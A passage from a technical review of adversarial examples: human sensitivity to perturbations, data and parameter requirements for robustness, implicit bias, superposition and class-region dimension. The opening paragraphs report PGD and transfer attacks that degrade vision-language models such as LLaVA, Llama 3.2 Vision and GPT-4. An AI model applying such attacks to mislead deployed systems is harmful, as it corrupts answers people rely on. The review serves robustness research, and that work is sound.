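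These budgets are a small fraction of those on RobustBench. The results aren't directly comparable, because Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured how much the wording and meaning of the model's descriptions changed, not how often it named the wrong object. At budgets below one grey level, an attacker would also have to give the model unrounded pixel values instead of an ordinary image file.

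*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) measured how accurately LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision answered questions about everyday photographs. PGD attacks made both models less accurate. Llama's accuracy was lower before the attacks but fell less, especially when the attacks were allowed to change the image more.

Attacks on commercial models depend mostly on transfer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used their multi-resolution method to make pictures that misled large commercial models. Zhang and colleagues doubt the method's value as a defence, but they list transfer to GPT-4 among its useful by-products. GPT-4 labelled only 44% of Bartoldson's 2,629 attacked pictures correctly, while people labelled about 64% correctly. Nobody reported GPT-4's score on the unaltered versions, so some of that gap may not be due to the attack. All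 this evidence is from 2024, so it is a poor guide to the commercial models of December 2026.

### Whether the same changes affect people

People still recognise a panda after a change of one grey level, but they might be slightly sensitive to the patterns that fool networks. Two well-known experiments tested for this sensitivity.

In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a flickering pattern to cut short their visual processing. The viewers had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog or snake and spider. The team had altered the pictures to fool ten networks at once, each with an added stage that imitated the blurring in the human eye. They changed each pixel value by up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet today.

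People made more errors on these pictures than on unaltered ones. They also made more errors than when the same perturbation was added upside down, so the effect was not just due to the amount of noise. In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two classes on offer, and viewers tended to choose the one the perturbation was aimed at. Bartoldson and colleagues note that pictures made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look.

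In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked people to compare two altered copies of the same picture. For example, networks might classify one copy of a vase picture as a cat and the other as a truck, and people would be asked which copy looked more like a cat. Neither did, so people who were insensitive to the changes would pick each copy half the time. People picked the "cat" copy slightly but reliably more often than that, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

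So the perturbations carry some information that people can use, though people are far less susceptible to them than networks are. Viewers in the 2023 experiment had to pick one copy, and their small preference doesn't mean that anyone mistook a vase for a cat, whereas the same kind of change made networks confident that a vase was a cat. Neither experiment shows that people use the same patterns as the networks. A perturbation aimed at "cat" may contain faint catlike edges or textures, and people may respond to those while the networks respond mostly to something else.

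Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which small L2 changes to ImageNet pictures misled people who had plenty of time to look. The changes misled people much more easily when the attacked network had been made robust. These results do not by themselves show that robust networks see as people do.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested that conclusion in November 2026. They took four robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. If f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give, and A and B are different labels, the search minimised

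−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x).

It adjusted the generator's inputs rather than the pixels, so the results contained object-like shapes instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

| Predictor of one person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A network that the search had targeted | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks, on pictures aimed at the others | 64.6–72.0% |
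| 17 other robust networks | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other people | 85.0–86.8% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two targeted networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person, and the average had to be 50%. The experiment could only show whether one network was closer to people than the rest, and none clearly was. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network that judged the pictures as people do would have scored about 86%.

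The 17 networks that were not used to make the pictures are a fairer test. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people noticeably more often. Adversarial training only constrains a network's answers on pictures within 4/255 of natural ones, and these pictures lay well outside that range.

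The comparison is still uneven because researchers can search a network directly for its mistakes, but they have no gradient for a person and can't ask one viewer the thousands of questions that a search without gradients would need. These experiments showed people only pictures made to fool a network. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual observers might make errors peculiar to them, which nobody has yet had the means to find.

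## 2018 to today: explanations from training, shared features and dimension

High-dimensional geometry doesn't require errors to be as close to ordinary pictures as they are, and fragile patterns in the data explain only some of these errors. To explain the rest, researchers have studied the amount of data, the number of parameters, which solutions gradient descent finds, and how networks store what they learn.

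### How many examples robustness takes

A training set can be large enough for accuracy but far too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two simple classes, one with mean θ and the other with mean −θ, where θ is a list of d numbers of typical size 1. Each input is its class's mean with random noise added to every number. The noise has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4), so in high dimension it is much larger than the signal in any single number.

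One labelled example is still enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but when the classifier multiplies the weights by a new input's values and adds up the thousands of products, the noise largely cancels, leaving the signal.

An attacker who can change every number in the input by ε can shift the score by ε times the total size of the weights, as in the linear explanation of 2014. The noise in each weight adds to that total, so it no longer cancels out. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, and it takes about √d examples to shrink the noise to the size of the signal. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 55 examples, whereas one was enough for accuracy without an attack.

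The lower limit, slightly below √d, holds for every learning algorithm. If the sample is too small, one perturbation per class makes the two classes look alike to any classifier trained only on that sample. The same perturbations therefore work against all such classifiers, which is a simple form of transfer.

But the shortage depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, where rounding also works, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

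Real networks show the gap too. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered test pictures was about 87%. On a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did.

The extra training pictures don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into a part that depends on the right label and a part that depends only on whether the attack changes the answer. Unlabelled pictures can reduce the second part, and adding them improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This fits the later gains from millions of generated pictures.

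A lack of data explains the errors of adversarially trained networks on new images better than it explains the failures of ordinary networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled networks on every digit they had been trained on, so the errors don't appear only where examples are missing. Networks trained on 50 million points from the two spheres also still made errors near points they classified correctly, which Schmidt and colleagues attributed to the type of network. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for similar simple data that more examples can even widen the gap in ordinary test error between robust and standard models.

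### How many parameters robustness takes

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n times d, where d is the dimension of the input. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance in the input. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on noise in the labels, a model with p parameters that fits the data must have

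L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and assigns the n training inputs random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimension, a slowly changing function has nearly the same value at almost every input, so it rarely matches a mixture of labels. The chance that it fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of moderate size can produce only about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

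That many parameters are also enough, because a function can place a small bump of the right height around each training point, which takes n(d + 1) stored numbers.

The law can be compared with results on MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits. If all 784 pixels counted as dimensions, the law would require 47 million parameters. Digits vary in far fewer ways than that, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 0.9 to 9 million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law is therefore roughly right, and closer than the classical rule of one parameter per label, though Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison "highly speculative".

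Their estimate for ImageNet is less certain because it depends almost entirely on the dataset's effective dimension, which nobody knows well. Assuming a dimension in the thousands and 14 million pictures, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet networks might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. But they also cited an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters.

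The law has other limits:

- It applies to models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. A model that stops training earlier can escape it, as Nakkiran's network did when it stopped before memorising its wrong labels.
- The proof needs an assumption called isoperimetry, which is what makes slowly changing functions nearly constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that standard probability bounds are too weak to replace it for functions with a moderate Lipschitz constant.
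- A large Lipschitz constant somewhere doesn't show that errors lie near ordinary inputs or are easy to find. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, make this objection, much as Shalizi did to the Lipschitz account of 2013.

The law implies that a model must be large to be smooth, but it leaves open whether training a large model produces a smooth one.

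### Networks before training

Small perturbations change a network's answer even before training, when its parameters are random. Bartlett and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. For any given input x with d dimensions, a single step of length about ‖x‖/√d along the gradient very probably reverses the sign of the output.

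Near x, such a network behaves almost exactly like a linear function with random weights. In high dimension, a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to x, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is only about 1/√d times the length of x, where d is the number of input values. That is 1.8% of the length for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 by 224 color image. On trained networks, the DeepFool attack needed changes of 2.3% to 3.0% for CIFAR-10 and 0.19% to 0.27% for ImageNet. The match may be a coincidence, since the theorem does not specify the constant factor. For MNIST, the same rule gives 3.6%, but trained networks needed changes of 11% to 20%.

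*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) extended the result to convolutional networks. An earlier proof for these networks had given larger distances and no method for finding the perturbation. Daniely and Mehalel showed that a single gradient step of about the smallest possible length finds one with at least 95% probability. Their proof requires a fixed depth, limits on how much the layers widen, and smooth units. The last condition excludes ReLU, though they expect similar ideas to work for it.

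Depth matters in these proofs. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that a random network computes a nearly constant function if its depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, so changing the input barely changes the output.

The theorems describe random networks, before training. Such a network hasn't learned any correct answers, so strictly speaking it has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Adversarial training also starts from random parameters, but it ends with far fewer errors on nearby inputs.

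### Where gradient descent ends up

Many different settings of a large network's parameters fit the same training data. Gradient descent tends towards some of them even though the training objective doesn't explicitly favour them. This tendency is called implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, asked whether it leads to robust solutions.

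They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Earlier theorems describe what happens if training with very small steps continues after every example is right. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where N(xᵢ) is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. (Strictly, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution and may not be the best one.) Training therefore leads to small weights that still get every example right by a fixed margin. For a linear classifier, that rule places the boundary as far from the data as possible, which sounds like a recipe for robustness. With a hidden layer it can have the opposite effect.

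Their example has d training inputs. Input i has √d in position i and zeros everywhere else, and half the inputs have the label +1. Writing xⱼ for the j-th number of an input and yⱼ for the label of training input j, consider two networks:

- Network A computes the sum of yⱼ·max(0, 2xⱼ/√d − 1) over all j.
- Network B computes the sum of yⱼ·max(0, xⱼ/√d) over all j.

Both give exactly the right output, +1 or −1, on every training input. Network B has smaller weights, so the rule favours it.

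Let d be 10,000, so each training input has length 100. In network A, a hidden unit stays at zero until its number passes 50, so no change shorter than 50 can reverse an answer. In network B, all the other units sit exactly at the point where they switch on. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 numbers that belong to the opposite class. Each addition lowers the output by 0.0004, and together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2.8.

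Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Some network can withstand changes of order √d on these inputs. But in every network that training can converge to, whatever its width, a perturbation of order √(d/m) reverses the answer on all m training examples. The same perturbation, with its sign chosen by class, works on every example and every such network, so the theorem also covers universal perturbations and transfer between networks.

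The proof covers only training inputs, and only a limited number of them. In simulations with up to d^1.5 examples, a single small perturbation still changed the answer for at least 92% of them. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 hidden units hardly changed how large the perturbation had to be.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs. Their data form k clusters with centres far apart, and each cluster has one label. A network can classify new inputs accurately after training on about k·(ln d)² examples, which very probably include some from every cluster. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) reverses the trained network's answers, even though a robust network exists that withstands perturbations of size √d/8. The trained network reacts to the directions of all k clusters, while the robust one reacts only to the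 direction of the input's own cluster. If the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust.

This addresses why ordinary training misses the robust classifiers that well-separated classes allow, which the geometric theorems leave unexplained. In the clustered data, the classes are far apart, there are enough examples and the network can be arbitrarily large, so the failure comes from the training.

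The proofs cover a much simpler setting than photograph classification. They apply to two-layer networks and two classes, with data in clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular, and photographs of different things are seldom so unrelated. The perturbation in the theorems is also a weighted mixture of the cluster centres. On images, such a mixture would look more like the visible perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST than the noise-like ones that fool deep networks.

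### More features than dimensions

A competing explanation is based on how a network stores information. Here a feature is a direction in the values of a hidden layer that represents some property of the picture, such as fur or wheels. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 features at right angles to each other. But most pictures show only a few properties, so a network can store thousands of features in directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others, an effect called interference.

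*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first linked adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Its small networks became more vulnerable as they packed more features into each dimension, but the paper leaves open whether the same is true of networks used in practice.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) worked out which perturbations interference makes possible. In one small case, an input is seven numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to compress these numbers into two dimensions. Suppose it gives classes A to G the directions v₁ to v₇, evenly spaced around a circle. It multiplies each direction by the evidence for its class, adds the results, and scores each class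 by how far the total extends in that class's direction.

The most efficient attack for changing a classifier's answer from class j to class k changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ). The table applies this rule to an input that clearly belongs to A and an attack that targets B.

| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
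| B | 0.30 | +0.04 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.30 | +0.08 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.30 | +0.07 | 0.37 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| G | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.22 |

The input still belongs to A by a wide margin, but the network's scores for A and B are now equal, and a slightly larger change makes it classify the input as B. The largest changes are to C and G, which are unrelated to the choice between A and B, so the perturbation looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know how the network arranges its classes. With seven dimensions and no overlap, the attacker would need a change three times as long, and the input would then belong equally to A and B.

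In trained networks of this kind, the perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly in the directions the rule predicts. The cosine similarity of the found and predicted directions was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. When the hidden layer had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

Networks trained on unrelated inputs each arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When classes tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, separately trained networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. This may explain why different networks learn the same fragile patterns, a question Ilyas and colleagues had left open.

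Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared the strength of the push towards the uninvolved classes with the strength that the overlap predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

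In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

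Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so researchers instead tested how well a sparse autoencoder could rebuild a layer's values from a few features at a time in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. This should be harder when many features overlap. The autoencoder rebuilt the values more accurately for robust networks. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary pictures.

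These measurements fit the theory but don't establish the cause. A network that learns to ignore fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so adversarial training could reduce superposition as a side effect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness would change too.

Superposition also can't be the only cause, because attacks fooled the linear MNIST classifiers of 2013, which had no hidden layer to store overlapping features in. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, and that other weaknesses may matter more when a network has plenty of room for its features.

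### The region that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked instead at dimension in the space of pictures. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as all the inputs it labels that way with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesized that this region has far too many dimensions and therefore fills so much of the space that every picture lies close to it.

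They sampled the region by starting from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly moved the picture along the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", clipped the values to the valid range, and stopped when the network's confidence passed 90%. They collected up to a million samples and estimated the region's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along their main directions:

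(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. On a surface with d dimensions, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m is m^(−d). The second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the nearest 83% of the time in two dimensions, but only 15% of the time in twenty. An accurate estimate in high dimension would need an impossible number of samples, so the high values in the table are lower limits.

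| CIFAR-10 samples from one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The whole space has 3,072 dimensions, so by the first measure the ordinary network's region extends in nearly all of them. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the figure was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, gave a similar result even when the caption was a meaningless string of letters.

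Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The trend is clear in the plots, although Salvatore and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. The distance from random noise to the region also grew as the dimension fell. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed both patterns.

To explain why dimension should matter, they modelled the region as a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The average squared distance from a random point to it is about

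(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the squared difference between two random values averages 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

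### From correlation to cause

The sampling method may account for much of the correlation. Random noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. An ordinary network becomes confident after only a small change to the noise, so the samples stay near their starting points and still vary in almost every direction. A robust network needs a larger change, which removes more of the noise and lowers the ratio. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mostly restate that the region is close to every image, which is the fact it was meant to explain. The meaningless caption gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", which is consistent with this.

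Strictly, the region of pictures that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence has 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. Confidence varies continuously, so any picture labelled "cat" with 95% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of pictures labelled "cat" with more than 90%, and that ball has all 3,072 dimensions. The estimates therefore describe how the samples spread out rather than the region's dimension. People would also still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise in every pixel, so the pictures that people call cats vary in far more than 20 directions.

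The ellipsoid formula gives distances that are too large. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 0.33 to give a CIFAR-10 picture a randomly chosen wrong label. The formula also predicts little benefit from reducing the ellipsoid's dimension, the last part of the proposed remedy. If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish, going from 250 dimensions to 10 raises the distance by only 4%, from 21.7 to 22.6.

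Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. It makes networks less confident, typically 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A 90% threshold therefore selects unusually strong examples of a class for a robust network but fairly typical ones for an ordinary network. Repeating the measurement with a threshold adjusted to each network would show how much this difference in confidence affects the measured dimension.

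Results for one network in the study suggest that the link between dimension and robustness is loose. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, even though its participation ratios were high, ranging from about 1,400 to 3,016 depending on the class.

For most networks, the samples look like noise. For a few classes of the most robust networks, with participation ratios of roughly 80 to 300, the search turned noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Low dimension and human-like categories can therefore occur together, but this doesn't show that either produces the other.

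### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these accounts are compatible. The results on data and parameters show limits on what any training method can achieve, and the results on implicit bias help explain why ordinary training falls short of them. Many small changes add up in the random networks, the clustered data and the seven classes in two dimensions, as they do in the linear explanation of 2014. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a refinement of that explanation. In their view, linearity makes gradient attacks possible and the overlap between features determines which directions work. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they think a feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it.

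The accounts lead to different predictions about larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that extra parameters make a smooth solution possible, while the theorems of Frei and colleagues imply that ordinary training won't reach a robust solution however wide the network is. Experience is consistent with both, since larger networks do better with adversarial training but still have a robust accuracy of about zero when trained in the ordinary way.

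They also make different predictions about tasks with only two classes. If overlap between class directions were the main cause, a network with plenty of room for two classes should be hard to fool, whereas the implicit-bias theorems predict vulnerability with two classes. Small attacks fooled the two-class CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues, which is evidence against overlapping classes as the main cause, although other features inside those networks may still have overlapped.

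The two accounts that involve dimension suggest remedies that sound opposite but apply to different spaces. Stevinson and colleagues' results favour more dimensions inside the network, so that features overlap less. Salvatore and colleagues want fewer dimensions in the region of pictures assigned to each class. None of their 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce that dimension. Training a network to reduce it without using adversarial examples would test their hypothesis directly. Robust accuracy should rise if dimension is a cause, and should stay near zero if low dimension is only a by-product of adversarial training.
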